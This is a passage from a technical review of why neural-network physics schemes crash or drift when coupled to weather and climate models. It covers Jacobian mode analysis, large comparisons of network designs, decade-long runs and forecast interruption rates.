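One of the spurious modes in the full network had a wavelength of about 6,300 km, travelled at 44 metres per second and grew at 1.29 per day, or 3.6-fold each day. The network without upper-level inputs also had growing modes, but they were nearly stationary. One of them grew at 0.32 per day and resembled the patterns of moist and dry air that appear in detailed cloud simulations. From these cases, Brenowitz and colleagues concluded that growing modes are associated with crashes when they travel faster than 5 metres per second, but not when they are stationary. The table slightly overstates the match, because the analysis set entries of the original network's Jacobian to zero, whereas the stable coupled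 run used a network trained without those inputs.

The second pair of networks learned from a climate model with small cloud models embedded in its columns. One had run stably for years, and the other crashed every simulation within 2 to 15 days. Their directly calculated Jacobians were so noisy that even the stable network falsely appeared to have growing modes that travelled faster than 300 metres per second. Averaging the Jacobian over many slightly perturbed copies of the input removed the noise. With perturbations of 1%, the crashing network had many modes that grew at a rate of about 1 per day and travelled at 5 to 20 metres per second, while the stable network had only a few slow-growing ones.

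In the analysis, the unstable modes weakened as the perturbations got larger, and they largely disappeared at about 16%. To test whether this predicted stability in the full climate model, the team ran the model with the crashing network, giving each column the average output for 128 perturbed copies of its input. They tried five perturbation sizes from 1 to 25%, with four starting dates each. At 15% or less, no run lasted more than 21 days, while at 20% much longer runs became possible.

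This is good evidence that growing waves cause some of the crashes, but weaker evidence that the method can tell in advance which networks will crash. The threshold of 5 metres per second comes from the same few networks that it is supposed to sort. For the second pair, the team linearised around a column found by tracing a crash back to its origin, so they needed the crash first. The equations leave out the Earth's rotation and the change of wind with height, although the second pair's failures were outside the tropics, where both matter. Removing upper-level inputs worked for the first network but failed for the network that crashed in the second pair.

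Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that the two mechanisms act in sequence. Growing waves would carry the model to the edge of its training data, and extrapolation beyond that edge would produce the final, rapid blow-up. Their linear analysis covers only the growth of the waves.

### Ordinary chaos and numerical failure

Jing and colleagues explain the CMA interruptions differently. They take the size of both sides of their recursion and define an amplification factor $L = \lVert J_M + J_P \rVert$, the largest factor by which one step can enlarge a small error. Extreme weather makes the fresh error large. If the network also lacks the damping of real radiation, which cools unusually warm air faster, then in their account $L$ rises above 1, the error grows exponentially and the numbers overflow.

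The physical idea is reasonable, but the derivation does not support it. $L$ contains $J_P$, the Jacobian of RRTMG, so it has the same value whether or not the network damps anything. Missing damping can only appear in $J_f$ or in the fresh error. The derived inequality also gives only an upper limit on the error, so the error need not grow when the limit does. For example, if each step halves two quantities and also adds ten times the second to the first, $L$ is about 10, yet any error eventually dies away.

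The larger problem is that an amplification factor above 1 is normal for a weather model. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two forecasts from the same working model, started from very slightly different states, move apart exponentially. If small errors double every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems, the factor is about 1.002 per nine-minute step, and an error grows 32-fold in ten days. No forecast crashes because of this. The difference stops growing once the two forecasts are as different as two randomly chosen days of the same season, and both are still plausible weather. The linear recursion leaves out the terms that stop the growth, so it cannot show that growth ends in overflow.

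In a numerical failure, the state leaves the range of possible weather. Temperatures or winds grow until the program can no longer represent them or the equations have no sensible solution. At first, the error relative to a reference run looks much the same as in a forecast that diverges from the reference but remains physically possible. The two cases differ in whether something in the coupled model damps large anomalies.

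A mode's growth rate gives some indication of whether it is harmful. The standing mode that Brenowitz and colleagues found harmless grew at 0.32 per day, close to the rate of an error that doubles every two days (0.35 per day). The travelling mode grew about four times as fast. At these rates, the standing mode would grow by a factor of about 25 over ten days, and the travelling mode by a factor of about 400,000.

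Ainslie and colleagues tested growth rates on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional chaotic equation that is a common test case. They converted the largest eigenvalue of the one-step Jacobian, in absolute value, into a growth rate per unit of time, because the eigenvalue depends on the length of the step. The linear part of the equation alone implies an eigenvalue of 1.00025, so here too a correct model has an eigenvalue above 1. They trained 29 networks. Two predicted the next state directly and had eigenvalues of 1.049 and 1.062, or growth rates of 48 and 60. The other 27 predicted a rate of change, which a standard numerical method added to the old state. Their growth rates were at most 0.34, the same order as the true system's long-run rate of about 0.1.

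A learned parameterisation resembles these 27 because the host model multiplies its tendencies by the time step and adds them to the state. This keeps every eigenvalue near 1 as long as the network's response to its input is moderate. A network that had learned entirely wrong physics would also have eigenvalues near 1, so judging the network's quality requires comparing them with the growth rate of the true system. The travelling mode in the gravity-wave analysis corresponds to a growth factor of only about 1.008 per nine-minute step.

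The eigenvalue alone did not reliably predict whether a network would stay stable, even on this simple equation. The errors of the two direct networks grew hundreds of times too fast, yet they levelled off at the size expected for two unrelated states. Several networks with eigenvalues very close to 1 drifted into instability in the longest runs because the new errors they made at each step were large and kept adding up. The tests were limited to one equation and to networks that replace the whole model, and the researchers evaluated each Jacobian only at the starting state.

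Matching derivatives helps with long-run behaviour. According to a theorem in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024), a learned model that reproduces both the one-step values and the derivatives of a chaotic system stays close to some true trajectory of that system. If that trajectory is typical, the model's long-run statistics are also right. In some systems the trajectory is not typical, and a model trained on the derivatives still produces the wrong statistics.

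Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, applied Jacobian analysis to NeuralGCM, a full global hybrid model combining a conventional dynamical core with a network that supplies all the remaining physics. In their first runs with its 1.4-degree version, starting in January 1995, the model broke down between days 113 and 129. They took the state saved on day 90 and used power iteration, which repeatedly applies the linearised 24-hour forecast to a small disturbance and rescales the result until the fastest-growing pattern dominates. This avoids storing the full Jacobian matrix, which would be far too large for a global model. They found that the network was amplifying wind disturbances near the top of the model.

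They then tested this diagnosis by changing the network. Six columns of weights in its last layer set the wind changes on the three highest levels. Halving them kept the model below the team's instability threshold for a year, whereas the model crossed it within 110 days in all three tests that made random changes of the same size to the same weights. Setting the six columns to zero was worse than halving them, because the winds exceeded the limit of 150 metres per second. Setting all 18 columns for those levels to zero caused runaway temperatures, so the network's output at those levels probably also supplies damping that the model needs.

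A Jacobian describes error growth around one state, and a forecasting centre will find it hard to choose that state. Pantiukhin and colleagues, and Brenowitz and colleagues for their second pair of networks, each started from a run they already knew would fail. A centre does not know in advance which runs will fail, and a typhoon that takes the network outside its training data may not form until day six of the forecast.

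## Experiments that couple many networks to one host model

If nobody can calculate beforehand which networks will crash a forecast model, developers can test many networks in the model, one per run, and count the crashes. Every run uses the same host model, grid and starting state, so differences between the runs come from the networks.

### A neural network and a random forest

In the 2020 comparison by Brenowitz and colleagues, the neural network had the higher $R^2$ but crashed after about seven days, while the random forest finished the ten-day forecast. Both were trained on the same 130 snapshots of a 3 km simulation, drawn at random from 5 to 31 August 2016, and the offline test used 72 snapshots from the first week of September. The coupled forecast started on 5 August, so it ran through weather from the training period. Unusual weather is therefore an unlikely cause of the crash,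 and the inputs that caused it more probably came from the hybrid model's own errors.

In the offline test, the network's heating, averaged over the globe and the test week, was also more biased than the forest's, a warning sign that could not be seen in $R^2$. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that rare extreme rainfall distorted the network's training on squared errors.

That experiment had one network, one forest and one start date, so it could not show that forests are safer in general. Yuval, O'Gorman and Hill (2020), in *Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization*, tested this more directly. A random forest had already run stably in their idealised ocean-covered model, and they trained a network on data processed the same way. Where possible, the network predicted the fluxes of energy and water between layers instead of tendencies. Whatever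 leaves one layer enters the next, so these fluxes cannot create or destroy energy or water.

Coupled runs on 96 km and 192 km grids were stable with several network designs, and they matched the fine simulation's climate about as well as runs with the random forest did. The instability came back when the team gave the network temperature and humidity from all 48 levels instead of the lowest 30.

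The same approach has since worked with real continents. Levine, Mooers and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model*, replaced the deep convection scheme of NCAR's CAM6 model with a network that predicts fluxes, and the model ran for 15 simulated years on a grid of about 100 km. So a neural network can be stable where Brenowitz and colleagues' was not. But the three studies differ in training data, inputs, outputs and host model, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

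### What 108 networks showed

Researchers need many networks to isolate the effect of one design choice, because networks that perform similarly offline can behave very differently once coupled. This was impractical for years because most climate models are written in Fortran and machine-learning software mostly uses Python, so researchers had to transfer each network by hand. Ott, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *A Fortran-Keras Deep Learning Bridge for Scientific Computing*, wrote software that transfers networks automatically. They used it to couple 108 networks to the climate model that Rasp's team had worked on, which has embedded cloud models.

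They chose training data on which earlier attempts had failed. A network that Rasp's team supplied crashed after 128 steps, less than three simulated days. The five best of the 108 networks completed a five-year run. Networks with lower offline error generally ran longer, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between error and run length. (A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and −1 would mean that the network with the lower error always lasted longer.) But most of the networks that ran for several months drifted far from a realistic climate, often by more than 10 kelvin, and only two of the five best had temperature errors below 2 kelvin.

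The comparison included some very poor networks, which makes a correlation of −0.73 easier to get. Every network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of the three training algorithms, crashed within 1,000 steps, or about three weeks of simulated time. A developer will already have discarded such networks, and wants to know whether offline error still distinguishes among the rest.

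### 2,970 networks on an ocean-covered planet

*Navigating the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this question with 27 times as many networks in the same host model. The simulated planet has no land, prescribed sea temperatures and permanent summer in the southern hemisphere. The grid has 8,192 columns, roughly 300 km apart at the equator. The networks replaced the cloud model embedded in each column and predicted the combined heating and moistening by clouds, turbulence and radiation, which the host model needs every 30 minutes.

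The team defined a baseline design and eight variants, each with one change. Four variants each left out one input: the north–south wind, ozone, the angle of the sun, or the heating and moistening from the previous step (the network's "memory"). Another replaced relative humidity with specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per mass of air. The remaining three changed the training. One minimised the absolute error instead of the squared error. One left out dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training to prevent overfitting. The last used the same amount of data but took a third of it from a climate with seas 4 kelvin colder and a third from one with seas 4 kelvin warmer.

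The team trained 330 networks for each of these nine configurations, choosing the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings at random. They ran each network in the host model for one simulated year. The survival rate is the share of networks that completed the year. Online error is the typical difference from the original model in monthly mean temperature at each latitude and height, so it measures errors in climate rather than in daily weather.

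| Configuration | Completed the year (of 330) | Median online temperature error (K) | Mean offline heating error (K/day) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 141 | 3.48 | 1.93 |
| Specific humidity | 55* | 3.61 | 1.96* |
| No memory | 33* | 4.28* | 2.50* |
| No wind | 147 | 3.48 | 1.94 |
| No ozone | 185* | 3.69* | 1.93 |
| No sun angle | 178* | 3.34 | 1.93 |
| Absolute error | 248* | 4.64* | 1.91* |
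| No dropout | 94* | 2.51* | 1.85* |
| Three climates | 231* | 3.24* | 1.93 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the baseline. Online errors include only the runs that completed the year.

The baseline's survival rate was 42.7%. Training on absolute error raised it by 32.4 percentage points, the largest gain of any variant, and slightly lowered the offline error, but it increased the online temperature error by 1.16 kelvin, also the largest increase of any variant. Removing dropout gave the lowest offline error of any variant and cut the online error by 0.97 kelvin, but it lowered survival by 14.2 points. A developer ranking designs by offline error would have seen both changes as improvements, even though each made one of the two online measures worse.

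Lin and colleagues leave the cause open. A plausible reason for the absolute-error result is that a network trained on squared error learns the average of the possible answers, while one trained on absolute error learns the median. Suppose nine out of ten similar-looking columns have no convective heating and the tenth has 20 kelvin per day. The average is 2 kelvin per day and the median is 0. A network that leans towards the median would miss much of the heating from rare storms, and simulations that use it might be less likely to crash for the same reason. Emulator B in the previous section behaved this way.

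Training on three climates had no detectable effect on the offline error, but it raised survival by 27.3 points and lowered the online error by 0.24 kelvin. It was the only variant that improved on the baseline in every online measure. The likely reason is that a drifting hybrid model produces columns warmer or colder than today's, and the training data for these networks included such columns.

The humidity result fits this explanation. Relative humidity stays in much the same range when the air warms, whereas specific humidity rises. The networks that used specific humidity were only 1.5% worse offline, but their survival rate was 26.1 points lower.

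Leaving out ozone or the sun's angle raised survival, which the team had not expected. They suspect redundant inputs give a network more chances to learn coincidences in the training data. The sun's angle adds almost no information beyond the incoming sunlight, which is also an input. But ozone carries information because it heats the stratosphere, and the runs without it were 0.21 kelvin less accurate.

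### Offline scores within and between designs

Among the baseline's surviving networks, the rank correlation between offline heating error and online temperature error was 0.86. Much of this correlation comes from dropout, so it is weaker support for offline testing than it appears. The team drew each network's dropout rate at random, and a high rate made both errors worse. Among the surviving networks trained without dropout, the correlation was 0.35, and for moisture the team found no significant relationship.

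The team also scored all the networks on data from the three climates. This harsher offline test predicted the online error of the surviving networks less well than the ordinary test did, but it may predict survival better. Across the nine configurations, the rank correlation between low mean moistening error and high survival rate was 0.93 on the three-climate data and 0.53 on the ordinary test. The networks without dropout scored best of all on the ordinary test but worse than the baseline on the three-climate data.

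This is an after-the-fact calculation from nine averages, and the heating error on the same three climates gives only 0.65. It needs testing on new configurations before anyone relies on it. Still, it makes sense that data from unfamiliar climates should be more informative about crashes than about the accuracy of runs that stayed in familiar conditions.

### How many networks a comparison needs

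Of the 2,970 networks, the one with the smallest temperature biases by latitude and height came from the specific-humidity configuration, in which five out of six networks crashed. A researcher who trained only that network and a typical baseline network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about humidity.

To estimate how many networks protect against this, Lin and colleagues used the smallest effect that their tests had detected and that had a physical explanation, the 0.21 kelvin from leaving out ozone. They asked how many networks per configuration would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Their formula is

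$$n = \frac{(z_{0.80} + z_{0.95})^2}{6\,(P - 0.5)^2} \times \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Here $z_{0.80} = 0.84$ and $z_{0.95} = 1.64$ are the 80th and 95th percentiles of the standard normal distribution. $P$ is the probability that a randomly chosen network from one configuration has a larger error than one from the other. $P$ would be 0.5 if the choice between configurations made no difference. For ozone it was 0.421. The fraction comes to 164 networks. Only networks that complete the year have an online error, so the formula divides by the survival rate $\gamma = 0.427$, which gives 384 networks.

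The formula is for a one-sided test, where the researcher knows beforehand which configuration should be worse. The team's tests were two-sided, so the formula needs $z_{0.975} = 1.96$ in place of $z_{0.95}$, which gives about 490.

Detecting larger effects takes far fewer networks. By the same formula, 312 would be enough for the three-climate effect and 29 for the effect of dropout. The team recommends at least a few dozen networks per configuration and presents 384 as a reference point, not a rule. The required number would also fall if more runs survived or the networks varied less.

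### Scoring only the survivors

Discarding crashed runs can bias a comparison of online errors. If two designs produce equally accurate networks, but the worst half crash in one design, its survivors will have a lower median error and it will look more accurate. In the table, the networks without dropout have the lowest online error and one of the lowest survival rates, which is consistent with this bias.

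To check whether the loss of crashed runs had changed the ranking of configurations, Lin and colleagues tracked each configuration's median error through the year. Runs that crashed later still contributed errors early on, so a change in ranking should make the curves of two configurations cross. The baseline's curve crossed only the curves of configurations that the team had already judged no different from it.

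This check is reassuring but incomplete. The team computed errors only from complete months, so runs that crashed in the first month, when crashes were most frequent, have no recorded error.

It is safer to count a crash as a failure and compare the share of all trained networks that finished with an acceptable error. Half of the surviving networks have errors below the median, so the published figures give a rough estimate of this share. With three climates, 35% of all the networks completed the year with an error below 3.24 kelvin. In the baseline, only 21% did so with an error below the looser limit of 3.48 kelvin. Training on three climates is therefore better however one treats the crashes. The published medians are not enough to make the same comparison for dropout, because they show that 14% of the networks without it finished with an error below 2.51 kelvin but do not give the share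 of baseline networks below that limit.

### The Kaggle competition

In 2024 a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, offered $50,000 for the networks that best reproduced embedded cloud models in a version of the E3SM climate model. About 700 teams entered, and the organisers ranked them by offline $R^2$ alone. Hundreds beat a strong published U-Net, a network that processes the column at several vertical resolutions.

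Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then coupled the U-Net and designs based on those of the five winning teams to the climate model. They trained the six designs in five configurations with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 networks. A seed sets the random numbers from which training starts. The winners' offline lead over the U-Net almost vanished once all the designs used the same inputs and training settings, and single networks replaced the averages of several networks that the winners had used.

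In the standard configuration, 15 of the 18 networks ran for five years without drift. The exceptions were the three seeds of one design, ConvNeXt. Two configurations changed only the loss function. ConvNeXt became stable in both, but in each, one network of another design crashed in the fourth or fifth year. The two configurations that changed the inputs had larger effects. One supplied the same profiles scaled in three different ways. The other added tendencies from earlier steps, the changes due to the large-scale winds, and latitude.

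| Design | Standard inputs | Three scalings | Added inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net | Stable | All drifted or crashed | Stable |
| Squeezeformer | Stable | One of three crashed | Crashed within ten days |
| Pure ResLSTM | Stable | Stable | Larger spread between seeds |
| Pao Model | Stable | All drifted or crashed | One of three finished |
| ConvNeXt | Drifted | All drifted or crashed | Stable, lowest temperature error |
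| Encoder-Decoder LSTM | Stable | Stable | Larger spread between seeds |

The added inputs improved the offline score of every design. Online, they turned ConvNeXt from the worst design into the most accurate for temperature, and they ruined the Squeezeformer, which had the best offline scores. (Ten of the 18 runs with added inputs also stopped in the fifth year because of a memory fault in the coupling software, so the team compared only the first four years.)

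The Squeezeformer and the Pao Model, the two designs that crashed with the added inputs, both use attention, which lets the output at one level depend directly on the input at any other. The team asks whether attention learns links between distant levels that do not hold once the network is coupled. Three seeds per design are too few to answer that or to show that a design is reliable. Even if all three networks finish their runs, the design's true survival rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 5% significance level.

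The results on memory also conflict between studies. On the ocean-covered planet, removing memory cut the number of surviving networks from 141 to 33. Yet most networks in the standard Kaggle configuration were stable without memory. In *climt-paraformer* (2026), a smaller comparison in a simple host model, the network with the longest memory performed worst both offline and online. A design choice that helps in one host model therefore needs to be retested in others.

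Coupled runs of all six Kaggle designs also had similar biases. They contained too little water vapour in every configuration, particularly in the tropics. Comparing the networks with each other cannot reveal an error they all share, and the contest's $R^2$ score gave no extra penalty for errors that always have the same sign.

### Coarse grids and a single starting state

Neither study closely resembles a weather forecast. A year on the ocean-covered planet takes 17,520 steps with 8,192 columns each, or about 144 million calls to the network, close to the 150 million that a radiation network would need for one ECMWF forecast. The Kaggle grid has only 384 columns, so a five-year run makes about 50 million calls, a third as many as that forecast. Its columns are about 1,300 km wide, far too coarse to represent a typhoon.

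Both studies prescribed sea temperatures. This would matter little in a ten-day forecast, because the sea changes slowly, but over a year the prescribed temperatures keep the air near the surface close to its normal state and may prevent some crashes. Both studies measured online error against the original climate model rather than observed weather, so a low error means only that the network reproduced that model well.

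These experiments differ most from operational forecasting in their starting states. All 2,970 runs on the ocean-covered planet began from the same state, which the climate model had produced, and covered the same period as the training data. A real forecast starts from a state estimated from observations, and that state may not be in balance with the model. The experiments also ran hundreds of networks from a single start date, but a forecasting centre chooses one network and runs it from hundreds of dates. A survival rate of 43% across networks therefore does not estimate how often the chosen network would interrupt a forecast.

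## Long continuous simulations

In a run of several years, a hybrid model encounters states that are too rare to appear in most ten-day forecasts. If a state that can crash the model occurs somewhere on the globe once every five years on average, a ten-day forecast has about a 0.5% chance of encountering it, while a ten-year run has an 86% chance.

Small errors that always have the same sign also need time to add up. If a network heats a region by $h$ kelvin per day too much, and other processes remove extra warmth over a time scale $\tau$, the region is too warm after time $t$ by

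$$T'(t) = h\,\tau\,\big(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\big).$$

A scheme might heat a region by $h = 0.05$ kelvin per day too much. If the region loses the extra warmth with a time constant of $\tau = 40$ days, roughly that of radiative cooling in the lower atmosphere, it is 0.44 kelvin too warm after ten days and settles at 2 kelvin too warm after some months. If nothing removes the extra warmth, the error passes 18 kelvin within a year. Water vapour can build up in the same way where a scheme produces too little rain.

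A simulation can drift until it is useless without crashing. Pantiukhin and colleagues ran NeuralGCM for 20 years with and without their edit to its weights, correcting the global air pressure in both cases. All six edited runs stayed within the team's limits throughout, and none of the six unedited runs did so beyond four years. But the team chose the limits after the runs, and they were very wide. The global mean temperature at 850 hectopascals, about 1.5 km up, could be anything from 200 to 320 kelvin, so a run that was 50 kelvin too cold would have passed. The comparison with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, is more informative. In five of the edited runs, temperatures stayed close to ERA5 for the 5 to 11 years available.

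### Learned cloud microphysics in ICON

*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (June 2026) trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and ran each one until it crashed or reached ten simulated years. The networks replace ICON's cloud microphysics scheme, which calculates how droplets, ice, rain, snow and graupel (soft hail) form, grow and turn into one another.

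The training data come from a global ICON simulation with a 5 km grid, fine enough to form storms without a convection scheme. It covers 22 days from 20 January 2020. The team discarded the first ten days, while the model was still adjusting to its starting state, and averaged the remaining 12 to 80 km. (They call these January data, although by their own dates most of the days fall in February.)

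The network treats each grid cell separately. It receives the pressure, the temperature and the amounts of water vapour and five kinds of cloud and rain particles, and it returns tendencies for everything except pressure. Since nothing happens in 81% of cells, one part of the network first classifies each cell as active or inactive, and the tendencies in inactive cells are zero. Fixed limits on the output, such as not allowing negative amounts of water, were also necessary for stability.

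Twelve days is a short sample, but the team argues that it is enough because microphysics depends on local conditions, not on season or place, and the global data include temperatures from 180 to 320 kelvin. They then put the network into an 80 km version of ICON with real geography, prescribed sea temperatures and a conventional convection scheme.

| Training samples | Network weights | Offline $R^2$ | Length of coupled run |
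| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.69 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.74 | At least 10 years |
| 30 million | 340,000 | 0.75 | At least 10 years |
| 20 million | 6,700 | 0.68 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 23,000 | 0.70 | 9 months |
| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.71 | 2 years |
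| 20 million | 1.3 million | 0.74 | At least 10 years |

A ten-day test would have passed nine of these ten networks, and a one-year test would have passed six. Only three reached ten years.

The team concludes that offline skill alone is not a good measure of stability, although the networks in this table with higher $R^2$ ran longer, with one exception. The network that scored 0.71 ran for 2 years, while the one that scored 0.72 ran for 1.3. Even so, the team could only find out which scores were high enough by running the model, since the network that scored 0.73 crashed in year six and the one that scored 0.74 ran for at least ten years. The table also gives only one run length per design, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

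Replacing a scheme upsets the balance of the rest of the model, so the team retuned the model both with the learned scheme and with the classical one. An automatic search adjusted uncertain parameters, such as those for turbulence and convection, to bring seven global measures of cloud and radiation into their observed ranges. The loss is the sum of the remaining deviations, so zero would be perfect. In January the loss was 0.14 for both versions. In July it was 0.47 with the learned scheme and 0.21 with the classical one.

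The team suspects that the network learned conditions specific to the few winter days it was trained on. Training it on July data would test this. The classical version also had more adjustable parameters than the learned one (17 versus 15), but that does not easily explain why the gap appeared only in July.

The tuned hybrid model did not drift over ten years. Its mean surface temperature was within 0.02 kelvin of the observed value, but this is a weak test because the sea temperatures were prescribed. Clouds covered 68.5% of the globe, compared with 63.5% in observations and 64.4% with the classical scheme. They reflected about 7 watts per square metre too much sunlight, while the classical scheme's error was less than 1 watt per square metre. The excess reflection could not cool the ocean because its temperature was prescribed. The learned scheme made the whole model three times slower,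 because the team had not yet optimised the code.

### Long runs in other models

Balogh, Saint-Martin and Geoffroy of Météo-France used a neural network to calculate the heating and moistening from deep convection (*Online Test of a Neural Network Deep Convection Parameterization in ARP-GEM1*, 2025). Belochitski and Krasnopolsky of the US weather service used a single network for all the physics of the Global Forecast System (GFS), from radiation to turbulence (*Stable Emulation of an Entire Suite of Model Physics*, 2021). Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a network called GRIST-MPS on 80 days of a 5 km simulation, spread over four seasons (*Global climate modeling with improved precipitation characteristics by learning physics*, 2026). *climt-paraformer* describes a convection scheme emulated by a transformer, a network that weighs several past states of the air.

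| Learned scheme | Host model | Longest run | Remaining errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARP-GEM1 convection | Global, 55 km grid, real geography | 30 years | High clouds, polar regions |
| GFS physics suite | Global, 100 km grid, real geography | 1 year | None reported for the year; up to about 0.1 K in mean temperature over ten-day forecasts |
| GRIST-MPS | Global, 120 km grid, real geography | 6 years | Up to 5 K in mean temperature; summer rainfall pattern |
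| Convection transformer | One column of air over a shallow ocean | 10 years | Two rainfall regimes merged into one |

The ARP-GEM1 run is by far the longest, and its network had one of the lowest offline scores. According to the 2024 preprint by Balogh, Saint-Martin and Geoffroy, the network's $R^2$ was 0.33, less than half that of the ICON network that crashed after five days. The two networks represent different processes, so an $R^2$ that is too low for one scheme is not necessarily too low for another.

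The preprint also describes a control run with the heating and moistening from deep convection switched off, and that run completed five years too. The host model can therefore stay stable without this scheme, and a network that returned zeros would have passed the same stability test. The 30-year run is better evidence that the network does no great harm than evidence that it represents convection well.

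Balogh, Saint-Martin and Geoffroy found that the 30-year averages agreed well with those of the original model. A year later, Balogh, Germain and colleagues (2026), in *Online test of a data-driven parameterization of deep-convection*, reported significant biases in the same run, particularly in high clouds. Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, traced the problem to columns with no convection. The original scheme is inactive in about 90% of columns, but the network returned small tendencies there, which moistened the upper air and produced spurious cloud.

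Adding a second network that decides whether convection occurs at all removed most of the cloud error. The new design had its lowest column-by-column error offline without this trigger, but its cloud errors in the coupled model were then at least as large as the old network's. The old design also had larger biases in version 2 of ARP-GEM than in version 1, so upgrading the host model can increase a network's biases.

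The improved scheme ran for five years in today's climate and for another five with seas 4 kelvin warmer, although it was trained only on today's climate. In the warmer run its typical rainfall error rose from 0.65 to 0.98 millimetres per day, or to 0.85 with relative humidity as the input. Germain and colleagues warn that a model that is stable with one scheme replaced by a neural network may not stay stable when networks replace others too.

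The GFS emulator is a much harder test because it replaces almost all of the model's physics at once. The network is small, with one hidden layer of 250 units and about 200,000 weights, and was trained on 414,000 columns. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky report that the year-long run was stable but give no climate statistics for it. The original physics still ran at every step to update the land surface and produce the model's other output, so the network did not determine everything that affected the atmosphere.

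GRIST-MPS needed more support from the conventional physics. Wang and colleagues kept the conventional heating in the lowest four layers and the conventional moistening in the lowest two, because the model otherwise crashed after a few days. They also discarded the network's output above 300 hectopascals. With these measures in place, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed. Two lasted six years, and the other six eventually became unstable. The published results come from the better of those two, so they show what the method can achieve rather than how a typical network performs. With only eight networks tested, the true proportion that would last six years could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

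In June to August, the chosen network produced a tropical rain belt 12.2 degrees of latitude wide, the same as observed, while the conventional physics produced one 13.8 degrees wide. The network's overall pattern of summer rainfall was less accurate, however, with a correlation with observations of 0.86, compared with 0.94 for the conventional physics.

### Late failures

The convection transformer ran for ten years with each of four memory lengths, but two simpler networks in the same comparison crashed. An LSTM, which carries a summary of past states from step to step, developed large swings in humidity and failed after 1,388 steps, just short of ten days. A plain network without memory followed the original scheme closely for at least two weeks, then failed abruptly after 2,620 steps, or about 18 days.

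These crashes happened in a single column, with no neighbouring columns or gravity waves to amplify an error. The simple setting also limits what the transformer's ten-year run can show. The run called the network every ten minutes, about 526,000 times in total, but always for the same place and in a climate that had already reached equilibrium.

Global models can take much longer to become unstable. *Beyond the Training Data* (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) had shown that the team's convection networks were stable in ICON for a year. In longer runs, the original versions became unstable after 1.5 to 3 years. The team then completed 20-year runs with modified versions. The version that used only the network was on average 1.03 kelvin too warm near the surface, compared with an error of 0.5 kelvin for the conventional scheme.

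### What a long run leaves untested

The 30-year ARP-GEM1 run passed about 143 billion columns through its network, nearly a thousand times as many as a radiation network would process in one ECMWF forecast. The run can be divided into 1,096 consecutive ten-day periods, all without a crash. If these were a fair sample of operational forecasts, the true interruption rate would be below 0.3% at the 5% significance level. A centre that runs two forecasts a day would then lose at most about two a year on average.

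The network's inputs in a long continuous simulation are not a fair sample of those it would receive in operational forecasting, because the run has only one starting state. Within a few months at most, the hybrid model settles into its own climate, and all later inputs come from that climate. If it is 5 kelvin too warm in some region, the run from then on tests the network on the warm version of that region, not the real one. An operational forecasting system restarts every few hours from a state that observations have corrected towards the real atmosphere.

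A long run also adjusts only once to an unbalanced starting state, and climate researchers often discard this period. The ICON team discarded the first ten days of its training simulation, a period that would cover the whole of a ten-day forecast.

Even the strongest typhoon becomes a broad, fairly weak low on the 55 to 120 km grids of the global runs above, whereas the lows that stopped some of CMA's forecasts were sharper.

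Restarting the model for each forecast can also prevent crashes caused by slow drift. The ICON network trained on 5 million samples drifted for 1.3 years before it crashed. A ten-day forecast would end long before such a drift became dangerous, and the next would begin from a corrected state, so a network that fails a long run this way may still be usable for weather forecasts. Restarting does not protect against crashes triggered by a rare state, because that state may already be present at the start or may form during the forecast.

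The correction at each restart is also incomplete, because the short forecast that goes into each new starting state comes from the same model. Some of the network's bias can therefore pass from one forecast to the next. A free-running simulation does not include this cycle, and Belochitski and Krasnopolsky list it among the tests still to do. They ran 24 ten-day forecasts from dates throughout 2018, and all of them finished. However, 23 of the starting dates had supplied the training data, and 24 successes are compatible with a true interruption rate of up to 12%.

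A stable climate also does not guarantee a good forecast. When Wang and colleagues tried GRIST-MPS in short-range forecasts, it again produced more realistic rainfall frequencies than the conventional physics, but its forecasts of several large-scale fields matched the actual weather patterns less well.

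## Repeated forecasts and the interruption rate

The test closest to a forecasting centre's daily routine runs forecasts from many start dates with the same network and measures the interruption rate, the share that stop before their planned end.

### Fifty forecasts at the China Meteorological Administration

Jing and colleagues ran this test with the first version of their radiation network, which they trained on data from 2022. They started 50 ten-day forecasts at random times in 2023, and nine (18%) stopped early, mostly because of unfamiliar extremes. They do not say how many failures typhoons and polar cold each caused, or on which forecast day the runs stopped.

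Another 50 random dates would probably have given a different number of failures. The usual 95% interval for nine failures in 50 forecasts is 8.6% to 31.4%. If the true rate were 8.6%, nine or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 31.4%, nine or fewer would be equally rare. Even at the lower end, a centre that runs two forecasts a day would lose about 63 of them a year.

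The team then retrained the network with data from the failed forecasts added, and all 50 forecasts finished. The first network had already finished 41 of them, and the other nine had supplied the extra training data, so a network that had improved only on those nine would also have passed. Fifty successes on new dates would have put the interruption rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence.

Holding back some of the nine failures would have made a stricter test. If the team had retrained on five and the new network had then finished the other four forecasts, they could have said with 95% confidence that retraining fixes at least 47% of such failures. They could also have retrained nine times, leaving out a different failure each time. If all nine of those forecasts had finished, the figure would have risen to about 72%, but training the shortwave network alone took 68 hours per run.

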